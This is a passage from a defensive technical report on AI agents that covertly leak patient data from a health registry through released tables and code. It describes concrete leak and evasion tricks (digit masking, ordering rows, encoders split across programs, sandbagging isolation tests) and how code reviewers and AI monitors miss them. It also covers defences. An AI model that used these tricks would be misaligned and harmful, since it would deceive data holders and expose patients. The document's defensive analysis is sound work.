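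The choice of task also matters. One cipher changed letters but left numbers alone. The gap stayed near zero when the task was to answer the original question, so an auditor who tried only that task would have found nothing. The gap rose sharply when the task was to find remarks about being tested.

To apply the method to the registry's table, the data holder would need a task with known answers and the real receiver or a faithful copy. Tasks are easy to find. For example, the data holder could ask both models to guess patients' HIV status with and without the table. If the agent is the receiver, the data holder might be able to run a copy in isolation, but the agent could deliberately do badly, which Anwar and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness. The data holder can't run this test if the receiver is a person outside.

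The hardest requirement for the auditor is to ask about the right patients. Guessing "negative" for everyone's HIV status is correct for 90% of the 10,000 patients in the registry. A receiver who learns the status of 800 patients from the table would gain 10 percentage points of accuracy on those patients, but only 0.8 points on the whole registry. With a four-bit message about four patients, the gain on the whole registry would be about 0.004 points. The auditor doesn't know which four patients to ask about, or whether the message concerns HIV at all.

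A zero gap also doesn't mean that a table is safe. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications in a negative tone if the applicant was English and a positive tone if the applicant was Welsh. An ordinary model could predict the loan decision from the tone as well as the intended receiver could, with about 88% accuracy, so there was no positive gap. Similarly, a table that let everyone read a patient's diagnosis would have a gap of zero. For a data holder, the harm is the receiver's gain, whoever else can read the message. The gap only helps to show whether someone concealed the message.

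### Why the encoder must be in the program

The reviewer has one considerable advantage over the warden, which is that the program must contain the instructions for encoding the message. The registry's agent has no real patient's HIV status when it writes the program, so the encoding has to happen while the program runs. Some step has to read the HIV field, or other fields that reveal it, and some step has to let the result affect the output.

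The reviewer can therefore inspect the encoder, even if the output is perfectly secure by Cachin's definition. Cachin's warden knows the method but not the secret key. In the registry, the program must have access to any key it uses, so the reviewer can look for the key too. With public-key encryption, the program needs only the public key, so the reviewer couldn't read what leaked but could still find the encryption step.

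An agent that reads the records and writes the report itself can hide a message without leaving such a trace. It can look up a patient's diagnosis and encode it in the wording, the order of the findings or the number of decimal places. The encoding happens inside the model's calculations, and the reviewer receives only the finished report.

Inspecting a program is not enough if the agent that wrote it has already seen the records, as in Nixon and colleagues' study. The agent could choose one of the 16 specifications based on four patients' HIV status, then submit a program that contains only that specification. The program wouldn't need to mention HIV, because the agent would already have made the choice.

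Unreleased results create the same problem. If an agent could view its results before requesting their release, as OpenSAFELY's researchers do, it could use its choice of which tables to request to pass on information about results that are never released. With ten harmless tables to choose from, it could request any of 1,024 combinations, including none, which is enough to encode ten bits. An agent that sees only released tables can let them influence its next program, but that choice can pass on only information that has already been released.

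The encoder can also be outside the agent's own code, for instance in a software package that the program loads. The reviewer's advantage is therefore limited to code the reviewer can inspect, and even then the reviewer may not recognise an encoder.

### Training code that stored its data in the model

In *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017) tested a similar arrangement with trained models. An outsider supplies the training code, and the data holder runs it in isolation on private data. The outsider sees neither the data nor the training, but later gets the model or can query it. The researchers showed that fairly small changes to the training process could make a model store its training data while still performing its official task well.

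One model that classified texts leaked 70% of its 10,000 training documents with no loss of accuracy. Another predicted gender from photographs and gave only a one-bit answer to each query, yet the researchers could reconstruct 17 complete faces from its answers. Song and colleagues compare their attack to a covert channel and membership inference to a side channel. Membership inference exploits information that a normally trained model reveals by accident, while their training code puts the information there on purpose.

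A model with a million parameters and one spare bit in each could carry 100 bits about every patient in the registry. Song and colleagues found that smaller models did about as well on the official task but stored hidden data less accurately, so requiring the smallest model that works gives a data holder some protection.

The study also proposes two defences. The data holder can replace the least significant bits of each parameter with random noise, which destroys anything stored there without affecting the model's performance. The data holder can also look for unusual patterns in the parameters, but this requires knowing what a normal model looks like, and one of the study's techniques left no visible difference.

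Later work has strengthened both the attacks and the defences. *Transpose Attack* (Amit, Levy and Mirsky, 2023) showed that models could carry tens of thousands of training samples out of a protected environment, and proposed a way to detect such models. *Mitigating Data Exfiltration Attacks through Layer-Wise Learning Rate Decay Fine-Tuning* (Thellier, Li and colleagues, 2025) described a defence meant to remove hidden data without having to detect it. Before releasing a model, the data holder briefly retrains it on its official task, making large changes to the early layers and small ones to the later layers.

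On a set of skin images, an attacker's copies initially had a similarity score of 95.6% with the originals. Ordinary retraining reduced this to 73.2%, and the new method to 11.5%. The model's accuracy fell from 72.7% to 70.5%. The method worked less well on one set of chest X-rays, where a model trained under a different attack didn't regain its performance after the treatment. Thellier and colleagues expect that attackers who know about the defence could store data more robustly. *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes hidden data that persists through later optimisation of a model. It suggests that rearranging the model's parameters could make the data hard to recover. It also notes that automatic detectors need many clean and compromised models for comparison, which data holders rarely have.

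SACRO-ML instead controls the training process. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes its wrappers around common training tools, which warn researchers about risky settings, detect when someone has changed the settings without retraining the model, and produce a report for the output checkers. This helps against carelessness and some clumsy tampering, but a program can hide data during training without changing the settings afterwards.

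Ritchie and colleagues write that research environments have no clear way to check a model for hidden data. They add that models are released rarely enough that each one could feasibly be reviewed in great detail. Song and colleagues advise data holders to demand the training code and understand what it does. They warn, however, that manual inspection might not reveal malicious intent, because much of the code in their attacks resembled standard machine-learning techniques.

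## What reading the code can establish

A program that hides a message must contain or load an encoder, so a reviewer may find it. Ritchie and colleagues consider this very likely for ordinary statistics. They argue that someone who sends code to a remote job system and wants to hide a record in a regression needs transformations that are easy to detect and have no genuine statistical use, so "any check on the code would clearly show unlawful activity". But for trained models, they expect hidden data to be easy to disguise in the code.

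For the claim to hold for an agent's programs, five things have to be true:

1. Code that leaks differs from code that does honest work.
2. The difference is visible in the text of the program.
3. Reviewers read well enough to notice it.
4. The code they read is the code that runs.
5. They can judge each submission without looking at any other.

### Honest code that leaks

Some leaks come from ordinary code. An honest researcher could have written the programs that produced the two clinic 9 tables, or the one that averages every column for the HIV-positive patients. The first condition therefore fails for composition and membership inference.

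Ritchie and colleagues had regressions in mind, and their argument suits regressions better. A variable that picks out one 60-year-old woman has hardly any honest use, but a program can create such a variable without singling anyone out in its text. Suppose the registry records each patient's main diagnosis, and the agent adds diagnosis to a regression that predicts readmission. The software correctly creates a separate yes-or-no variable for each diagnosis. If only one patient has a certain rare disease, that disease's variable equals one for her alone, and the coefficients can reveal whether she was readmitted. In the code, diagnosis is a single word in a formula, and many honest analyses include it, so whether it leaks information depends on the records.

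Hidden messages are a better target for code review, because the encoder is a step that honest code has no reason to contain.

### The Underhanded C Contest

The Underhanded C Contest gives some idea of how well a short program can conceal such a step. *Leaky redaction* (Akesson, 2009) describes the aim as writing a program that would pass a code review but secretly does something harmful, in a way the author could explain as a bug. *This year's challenge* (2008) asked for a short, simple C program that blocks out rectangles in an image but secretly keeps the blocked-out information somewhere in the new file.

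*2008 Winners* (XcottCraver, 2009) reports a record number of entries, more than 100. Many either scrambled the rectangle with a random-looking pattern that the entrant could later reproduce or left a copy of the original data at the end of the file, where image viewers ignore it.

John Meacham's winning program was 55 lines long and did neither. It works on a format that stores an image as text, with numbers for the brightness of each colour at each point. The program replaces every digit inside the rectangle with a zero, so 7 becomes 0, 42 becomes 00 and 255 becomes 000. All three mean zero, so the rectangle looks completely black. But the file still shows how many digits each number had, and so roughly how bright each point was. For a scanned letter with black ink on white paper, that could be enough to read the words.

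Meacham also had an excuse ready, commenting that he needed to process the file one character at a time to avoid a problem with a standard C function, and that a version without the leak would have been more complicated or buggy.

Akesson's third-place entry depends on a missing pair of parentheses. The program calculates bytes per pixel from the condition "256 > max" when it reads the image and from "max < 256" when it writes the result. These mean the same thing, but without the parentheses the first always gives 3 and the second always gives 6. The program therefore writes twice as much data as it processed, and the extra half is the original image, which is next in memory.

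Meacham's trick would work just as well in a table. Suppose the registry's program has to mask small cells and does so by replacing each digit with an x. For the three older patients at clinic 17, a readmission rate of 0.0% becomes x.x, 66.7% becomes xx.x and 100.0% becomes xxx.x. The masked cell shows whether none, some or all of the three patients went back to hospital.

The contest shows that such programs exist, but it doesn't measure how often reviewers miss them. The judges knew that every entry leaked, and XcottCraver still didn't find it easy to work out how. But C makes leaks unusually easy to hide. Akesson's trick relies on direct access to memory, which ordinary R and Python code doesn't have. The runner-up, Avinash Baliga, used a similar weakness, overwriting part of memory from inside an error check so that two bits of each hidden value survived.

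### What Rice's theorem rules out

Software can't find every such trick either, as Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given semantic property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A semantic property, such as "the output never depends on anyone's HIV status", depends only on what a program does when it runs, not on how it is written.

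No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it leaks data. For any program A, someone could write a second program that runs A, discards its results and then prints a patient's HIV status. The second program leaks the status if A eventually stops, and prints nothing if A runs forever. A perfect leak detector could therefore determine whether any program stops, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this.

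Despite this limit, a tool can still sort programs into "safe" and "unsure" without ever marking an unsafe program as safe, and the data holder can refuse the unsure ones. The data holder can also require the program's author to prove that it is safe, or accept only programs in a language too limited for the theorem to apply.

The theorem doesn't strictly cover a program with a time limit, because a checker could in principle run it on every possible set of records. This is impossible in practice, since a yes/no HIV column for 10,000 patients can be filled in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways.

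### How well reviewers read

Experiments on code review have mostly used ordinary security flaws that nobody took much trouble to disguise. Reviewers missed many of them anyway.

In an online experiment for *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 people review a change to a Java program. About 71% had at least three years of professional experience. The program contained two planted flaws: an error message that wrote personal data into a log, and a password function that used MD5, an outdated method of scrambling passwords. Each participant received one of four sets of instructions at random.

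| Instructions | Found the personal data in the log | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 1 of 33 | 7 of 33 |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 | 25 of 41 |
| The same, with a checklist of 22 items | 16 of 35 | 20 of 35 |
| The same, with 7 items chosen for this program | 19 of 41 | 28 of 41 |

The personal data in the log is more like a leak through a table, since the program sends private information out by a route it is supposed to use. Asking people to look for security problems raised the odds of finding a flaw about eightfold, but more than half still missed the data in the log. The checklists made no significant difference, even when every item was relevant to the program. Reviewers who had no special instructions and missed the log flaw most often said they had been concentrating on something other than security.

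The participants were volunteers whose only reward was a five-dollar donation to charity. A data holder could probably do better with specialists. Before the experiment, Braz and colleagues asked two security experts to review the same code without telling them about its two flaws, and the experts found both.

In an earlier experiment, researchers paid 30 developers to review the code of a small web application with seven known flaws of three common types. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones.

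These figures don't transfer directly to the registry. Leaks should be easier to find there because the reviewer can ask a narrower question, such as why a readmission program reads HIV status at all, but an author trying to deceive the reviewer would probably make them harder to find.

Somebody also has to read the code. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, analysed 196,212 code changes made by 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company told its engineers to double their output of completed changes with the help of AI. It reached that target after ten months. By then, total changes had grown to 3.1 times their early-2025 level but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer had doubled.

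The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human review declined because there was too much code for the reviewers to handle. Reviewers don't seem to have been more lenient with AI-written code. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same developer in the same month, the AI-written ones were just as likely to get a human review and received slightly more comments.

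The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. This gives a data holder little reassurance, because developers reverse a change when they notice something is wrong, and a hidden message doesn't break anything.

Open-source AI projects show a similar pattern, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations. Humans reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes that did, but weighting the results by contributor removed this gap. Among contributors whose work showed heavy automation, whom the paper calls fleet operators, the rate was below 30%.

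A data holder can avoid this by accepting only as many submissions as its staff can read, but it would then lose much of the speed that makes agents attractive.

### The code that runs

A reviewer who has read the agent's whole program has usually read only a small part of the code that will run. A 60-line readmission program may load packages for handling tables and dates, each thousands of times its length, and any of them could contain the encoder. If the program downloads the newest version of a package each time it runs, the package can also change between the review and the run.

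The data holder can prevent such changes by fixing the versions. It calculates a hash for the approved program and every package. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. The closed system then runs only files with matching hashes and has no network connection for fetching others. This check detects swapped files, but code that nobody has read can still pass it, so the data holder should choose the permitted packages itself.

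Files that look like data can also affect what the program does. Health researchers often supply lists of diagnosis codes or records to exclude. A list of "faulty admission dates" at clinic 9 that contained only 3 March would repeat the leak there without any change to the program.

Even if a program's files are fixed, it can behave differently on real records than on dummy ones. An instruction that applies only to tables with more than 5,000 rows will not run in a test on 500 dummy rows. A program in R or Python can also build a command from pieces of text and run it. If some of those pieces come from the records, the complete command does not appear in the code. A data holder can ban this feature, and a simple search will find its obvious uses.

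### Programs that leak only together

An agent can also split an encoder between two submissions. Suppose the closed system lets programs save files for later use, which is convenient if preparing the records takes hours. One program cleans the records and saves them in an order that depends on patients' HIV status. A later program produces the readmission table, listing the clinics in the order they first appear in the saved file.

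The cleaning program releases nothing, and the table program contains no reference to HIV, but the order of the clinics carries a message. A reviewer can notice it only by reading both programs together and following the file from one to the other. The data holder could instead make every program start from the original records, but each program would then have to repeat the preparation.

This solution does not help with composition, for which the reviewer also needs the history of everything released from the registry.

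### Non-interference

Reviewers can do better if they have an exact definition of what the program must not do. Non-interference means that changing a secret input never changes what an outsider sees. For a program P with permitted inputs x and secret inputs s, it requires

P(x, s) = P(x, s′)

for every x and every pair of secrets s and s′.

In the readmission analysis, x consists of the clinics, ages and dates, and s is the HIV column. If two versions of the registry differ only in which patients are HIV-positive, a program that does only the readmission analysis produces the same 80 percentages from both, but one that also makes a digit odd for an HIV-positive patient produces different percentages.

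The definition also covers the order of the clinics, the number of decimal places and whether the run ends with an error, provided the data holder counts these as part of what an outsider sees. It covers running time as well if a public log shows it.

A program can violate non-interference by accident. In Python, programmers often clean a table with a command that drops every row with a missing value. If HIV status is missing for 300 patients, the command removes them from the readmission analysis, so the resulting table depends on the HIV column. The program should select the columns it needs before it drops any rows. It is safer still for the data holder to supply only those columns, because a program that never receives HIV status can't reveal it unless another column does.

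Readmission is more difficult because the table is supposed to reveal something about it. If the program had to satisfy non-interference for the admission and discharge dates, it would produce the same table whatever happened to the patients. The data holder therefore needs a rule for what may be released, which computer scientists call a declassification policy. The rule names a calculation f, such as the 80 rates rounded to one decimal place, and requires that

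if f(r) = f(r′), then P(r) = P(r′)

for any two sets of records r and r′. In other words, two registries with the same 80 rounded rates must lead to the same output, even if different patients went back to hospital. This leaves no room for an extra message in the digits, the order of the clinics or anything else.

But reading the code doesn't show that f itself is safe. If f is the clinic 9 table without the patients from 3 March, a program can follow the rule and still help expose one woman's readmission. The HIV study's column averages raise the same problem.

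### Taint tracking

Taint tracking automatically checks where sensitive data goes. The software labels the data when it enters the program, labels everything the program calculates from it, and raises an alarm if a labelled value reaches the output.

*Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening* (Shukla, Bellov and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the source code of applications built around AI agents. Each value has a label with one bit for each category of sensitive data, such as personal details or passwords. If a bit is 1 for any value used in a calculation, it is also 1 for the result. After the system corrected the risky code it found, leaks fell by 91% even under the more demanding attacks. But the attackers in these tests could only send inputs to the application, not write its code as the registry's agent can. The system also relies partly on a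 language model to assign the labels.

Tracking a value through a calculation is fairly easy, but conditions are harder:

```
digit = 0
if hiv == 1:
    digit = 1
```

The program never copies anything from `hiv` to `digit`, but anyone who sees the digit knows the patient's HIV status. The tracker therefore has to label everything a program changes under a condition that depends on labelled data. If the patient is HIV-negative, the last line never runs, so a tracker that only watches the program run would let the zero reach the output without a label. To prevent this, the tracker also has to analyse the code that a run skips.

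This caution leads to false alarms. For example, a tracker would label the result of `hiv - hiv`, although it is always zero. The data holder can accept false alarms for HIV status, because a legitimate readmission program doesn't need that column. Labels are little help for the dates, because every legitimate readmission program uses the dates to produce its output. The tracker would put the same label on 80 rates as on a coded list of the patients who went back to hospital. One solution is to let only the data holder's function for calculating and rounding rates remove the label.

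### Restricted languages

The data holder can also limit what the agent can write, as DataSHIELD does with its fixed set of commands. Suppose the registry's language has only four operations: select patients by named fields, group them by named fields, count them or average a field, and send the result to the data holder's software for rounding and sorting.

The readmission program would take only a few lines, and the reviewer can find out whether it uses HIV status by searching for the field's name. The program can't change a single digit, because none of the four operations does that. Rice's theorem applies to languages in which people can write any program, so it isn't an obstacle here.

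The disadvantage is that researchers can't use a new statistical method until somebody adds it to the language. OpenSAFELY avoids this problem by restricting only how code selects patients and variables, but an agent could still put an encoder in the unrestricted statistical code.

Ritchie and colleagues write that blunt controls have worked well in research environments because they save time on most outputs and leave more time for the difficult ones. A restricted language could save time on code review in the same way, since only analyses that can't be written in it would need full review. But its four operations would still let the agent leave out the patients from 3 March or use a tracker.

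### Machine-checked proof

If the data holder wants to allow a general language, it can require the agent to submit a formal proof of non-interference with its program. A small piece of trusted software checks every step of the proof, and the data holder refuses any program without a valid one. Finding a proof can be very difficult, but checking one is mechanical, so the data holder doesn't have to trust whoever wrote it.

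Such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs are about the compiled code, which is what a computer executes, so they avoid the risk of errors introduced in translation from the source code.

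EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs covering 239 starting points for fuzzing, a common way to look for bugs by feeding a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. The proofs show that no input under 64 megabytes can cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check in a model of a Linux system with a RISC-V processor.

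The proofs don't cover larger inputs, code that these tests can't reach, or differences between the model and a real machine. They also don't address where information goes. A program that puts a patient's HIV status in the last digit of a percentage could meet the same standard because it doesn't crash. Non-interference, which compares what a program does with different secrets, is a different theorem. Still, if AI can produce proofs for 123 libraries, a proof for a short table program seems feasible.

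Someone also has to check that the agent has proved the right thing. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that a checked proof holds only for its own model and specification, and that getting these right has become the bottleneck as proofs get easier to produce. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports a similar experience with a cryptographic protocol: Claude did most of the work, but people still had to check the definitions and theorem statements.

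An untrusted agent could exploit this by defining the output as the 80 rates without the order of the clinics, and then correctly proving that the output doesn't depend on HIV status. The data holder, rather than the agent, should therefore write the statement to be proved. For non-interference, the statement is short, and the data holder can reuse most of it for other analyses.

A proof also depends on the parts of the system that are assumed to work. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) describes how a formally verified library from the company Cryspen gave wrong results because another component it used had a bug. Symbolic Software harshly criticizes Cryspen, but both agree that the limits of verification should be clear. Writing for Cryspen, Bhargavan (2026) says in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that developers should be precise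 about what they have verified and what they assume.

### Rejecting whatever is unclear

Supporters of code review have a good answer to many of these difficulties. The agent must show that its program is harmless, so the reviewer doesn't have to find the trick in every program. She can insist on short programs made from standard functions and send back anything she doesn't fully understand.

Many of the contest entries would probably have failed under this rule. XcottCraver notes that removing a pixel by shifting or masking its value always looks a bit odd, and a strict reviewer could refuse the program for that reason alone. The rule is also easier to apply to agents than to people, because an agent can rewrite a program three times in minutes, while a researcher may lose weeks doing so.

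The leak in Meacham's program would be hard to catch in review because the code was short and looked straightforward. By his account, a safe version would have been longer, so a preference for short code could have favoured the leaky one. A better defence would have been to make the program write the image with a trusted function that stores every zero the same way. The registry can do the equivalent by accepting only numbers from the agent's program and using its own software to mask, round, sort and lay them out.

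Strict review has drawbacks. A data holder that accepts only short programs will turn away a lot of useful research unless it prepares the records itself. Each refusal also helps the agent learn what the reviewer will accept.

Strict review is still a strong defence against hidden messages about a field the analysis doesn't need, and the claim by Ritchie and colleagues is nearly true in that case. But strict review wouldn't have protected the patient at clinic 9, because both of those programs could be short and standard.

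## AI reviewers, test runs and error rates

Strict review requires reading every program, but agents can write programs faster than people can read them. The data holder can use an AI reviewer, a language model instructed to look for leaks. Another option is to run the program under controlled conditions and check what its output depends on.

### What an AI reviewer receives and returns

*ReLEAF* (Ito, Hsu and Ogata, 2026) describes the nearest working example, a system from Kyoto University for sharing records of how schoolchildren study. The system uses PySyft. Researchers explore an artificial dataset, then write a Python function to check a finding on the real records. They submit the code with their research question. An AI reviewer compares both with written criteria, such as a ban on values for individual pupils, and returns "approve", "reject" or "unsure". A human expert makes the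 decision.

The AI reviewer was sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient. It repeatedly rejected one researcher's analysis because of small groups, but the expert approved it. It also approved a table that grouped pupils by how many weeks they had been active. The expert rejected the table because, although it hid the scores of small groups, it could still show that the least active group contained a single pupil. The request contained only the question and the code, not the records needed to determine group sizes.

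Seeing the results would help a reviewer notice such a group. But if the results are unreleased, the model has to run inside the closed system, since sending them to an outside service would itself be a release. Earlier submissions can help too. In a test on ordinary software, *PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) found that AI review tools caught 42% to 79% of 208 planted attacks, and that access to earlier changes raised the share caught by 4 to 11 percentage points. The paper gives no false-alarm rate.

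There is also a case for withholding the agent's explanations from the reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an AI check on the commands of a coding agent. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve a command. When Anthropic included the explanations and the output of the agent's tools, the check did worse at catching agents that overstepped their instructions. The registry's data holder could likewise describe the approved purpose in its own words and remove all comments from the code before review. Removing the comments would also remove any instructions to the reviewer that they contain, a danger that *The End of Code Review* (2026) says organisations should take seriously.

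If a reviewer returns only a verdict, the person checking it has to read the whole program. Shukla and colleagues built a scanner that returns a ranked list of risks, each with its location in the code and the data that reaches the output there. For the registry, such a report might list line 14, where the program reads HIV status, and line 52, where that value changes the rounding. A person can confirm or dismiss this in a few minutes.

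### How well AI reviewers have done

No published study appears to have tested whether AI reviewers can catch covert leakage through statistical results, so the available figures come from related tasks. ReLEAF comes closest, but nobody in its trials tried to deceive the reviewer. In the largest trial, the human expert didn't read the code in detail if the labels made the output clear. Ito and colleagues acknowledge that false labels could disguise private information under this policy.

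One such task is finding privacy leaks in phone apps. In *Towards LLM-Enhanced Android Taint Analysis*, Miazzo, Alecci and colleagues (2026) tested tools on DroidBench, a public collection of 190 test cases. Google's Gemini 3 Flash found 95% of the leaks, and 96% of the leaks it reported were real. FlowDroid, a conventional taint tracker, found 42% in its default settings, and 83% of the leaks it reported were real. FlowDroid found none of the leaks that pass through a condition, such as when a program sets a digit to 1 if a patient is HIV-positive. Gemini scored 0.94 out of 1 on these leaks, using a measure that accounts for both missed leaks and false alarms, while a smaller open model scored 0.22.

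In five real apps, Gemini reported 17 leaks that FlowDroid had not, and 16 of them were real. But it missed several that FlowDroid reported, which is a reason to use both. Since DroidBench is public, the models' training data may include some of its answers.

Malicious software packages are a harder comparison, because the people who write them want to avoid detection. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, whose combined scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.99. The models caught most malicious packages but often flagged safe ones. They were good at recognising familiar code patterns and worse at detecting behaviour that is harmful only because of its context or the author's intent. A leak through the sorting or rounding of a table is this second kind of behaviour, because both are ordinary steps.

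AI scanners also have trouble with large files. In *CASHEWS*, Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues (2026) found that scanners analysed only 69% to 86% of 512 large package files. Removing irrelevant code first raised this to at least 98.8% and cut the share of missed malware by up to 18.6 percentage points. A data holder should refuse any program that loads a file its reviewer couldn't read in full.

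Anthropic's check has the lowest false-alarm rate of these systems, wrongly blocking 0.4% of 10,000 harmless actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

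Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the check blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands, against 13.6% for paid human testers. On attacks that Apollo Research designed to defeat it, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the check more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. That information is a strong clue when an agent is sending files somewhere, but the registry's reviewer has no such clue because every leak is inside a table that the data holder itself releases.

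*DPrivBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the registry's problem. It tests whether models can tell if an algorithm limits the effect of any one person's record as strictly as its author claims. The harder part has 125 questions based on research papers, and the claim is false in 83 of them, often because Wang's team removed a condition or changed a step. The published scores imply that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 accepted about 10% of the false claims and rejected about 15% of the true ones. Newer models probably do better, but these questions came with a precise description of the algorithm and the claim, which a reviewer of ordinary code doesn't get.

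### When leaks are rare

When leaks are rare, a reviewer that catches 90% of them can still be wrong about most of the programs it flags. Suppose the registry receives 10,000 submissions and 10 of them leak. The reviewer flags 9 of the 10. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the 9,990 programs that don't leak, that adds about 200 flags. Only 9 of the roughly 209 flags, or 4.3%, are correct.

A better catch rate would hardly change this. Catching all 10 leaks would raise the share of correct flags to 4.8%. The false-alarm rate matters far more:

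| Honest programs wrongly flagged | False flags | Correct flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1,499 | 9 | 0.6% |
| 2% | 200 | 9 | 4.3% |
| 0.4% | 40 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 47% |

Tests usually make a reviewer look better than this, because they contain a higher proportion of bad programs than real life does. Ryan and colleagues used about ten safe packages for each malicious one, but they estimate that the ratio on PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, is about 73 to one.

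Low rates of correct flags have led some organisations to abandon security tools and schemes. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), the software project curl permanently closed its reward scheme for security reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) describes malware detectors for PyPI with false-alarm rates of 15% to 30%. Analysts had to inspect more than 4,000 false alerts a week, and some organisations switched their tools off. A low false-alarm rate makes the work manageable. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) set its detector to a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and ran it on 91,949 packages over 37 days. The detector found about 2.5 malicious packages and raised about two false alarms a day.

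Even the 209 flags are useful if people keep reading them carefully. Reviewing them at half an hour each takes about 105 hours, compared with 5,000 hours for all 10,000 submissions, and they include nine of the ten leaks. But a checker who has dismissed a hundred false alarms may dismiss the next one too quickly. AI help may also direct reviewers' attention to the wrong things. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that reviewers with AI help report more low-severity problems but no more high-severity ones.

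The data holder could instead return every flagged program to its agent for rewriting. Anthropic does something similar with blocked actions, and brings in a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. False alarms then do less harm, but a dishonest agent gets more attempts. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of passing, seven attempts give the agent a better than even chance of getting a program through. So the data holder has to limit attempts and count the refusals for each agent and user.

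The number of flags an agent receives is better evidence than any single flag. If an agent leaks data in all 50 of its submissions, the reviewer should flag about 45 of them, compared with about one of 50 from an honest agent. This assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent. If the reviewer doesn't recognise a particular trick, it may well pass all 50 leaking submissions.

The figure of 10 leaks in 10,000 is also an assumption. Human wrongdoers are scattered, but copies of one AI model may all behave the same way, so leaks could be absent for months and then appear in a large share of submissions.

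### Why a second reviewer may add little

Adding another reviewer with the same error rates looks like an easy improvement. The data holder can act if either of them flags a program, or only if both do. With independent errors, the results for the same 10,000 submissions would be:

| Rule | Leaks caught, of 10 | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 9 | 200 | 4.3% |
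| Flag if either does | 9.9 | 396 | 2.4% |
| Flag only if both do | 8.1 | 4 | 67% |

Under the "either" rule, the share of missed leaks falls from 10% to 10% × 10% = 1%. Under the "both" rule, it rises to 19%, but false flags almost disappear. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) found the same trade-off with real tools. Its most accurate setup flagged a package if either of two detectors did, but the paper recommends requiring both where false alarms are intolerable. Anthropic's check has two stages. A quick filter wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower second look reduces this to 0.4% but raises the share of artificial data thefts missed from 1.8% to 5.7%.

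The improvement from 10% to 1% assumes that the two reviewers' errors are independent. Suppose 5% of leaks use a trick that neither reviewer recognises, and each reviewer misses another 5% at random. Together they would still miss about 5.3% of leaks. Adding more reviewers who don't recognise the trick could not reduce that below 5%.

AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. The overlap was larger for models from the same company and for more accurate models. The 60% figure doesn't show how often two AI reviewers would miss the same leak, because a verdict of "leak" or "no leak" has only one wrong answer, but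 it is a good reason not to assume that their errors are independent.

A majority vote among models isn't necessarily more accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer.

*DPrivBench* includes a good example of different models missing the same flaw. A standard result is that, if no person is in two groups, running a calculation on each group reveals no more about anyone than the most revealing calculation does. Wang and colleagues changed the condition so that only neighbouring groups on the list had to be separate. The first and third groups could then overlap, so the result no longer held. One model noticed the change in one of its five attempts, and the others missed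 it in all five, presumably because the question looks like the textbook version.

Reviewers from different companies should share fewer such habits. It also helps if the reviewer isn't the model that wrote the program, as *The End of Code Review* points out. But different models can still fail together because they lack the same information. For instance, none of them can tell from the code that only one patient has a certain rare disease. An independent check therefore needs different evidence as well as a different model. *Refute-or-Promote* describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents, some instructed to argue against the finding, unanimously confirmed a security flaw that a single practical test later showed didn't exist.

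### Paired test runs

The data holder can test the registry program by running it on the real records, then on a copy with the HIV column shuffled, so that the same 1,000 positive results belong to different patients. It then compares the two outputs character by character, including the order of the rows and any error message. If the readmission table changes, the output depends on HIV status, which the approved purpose doesn't need.

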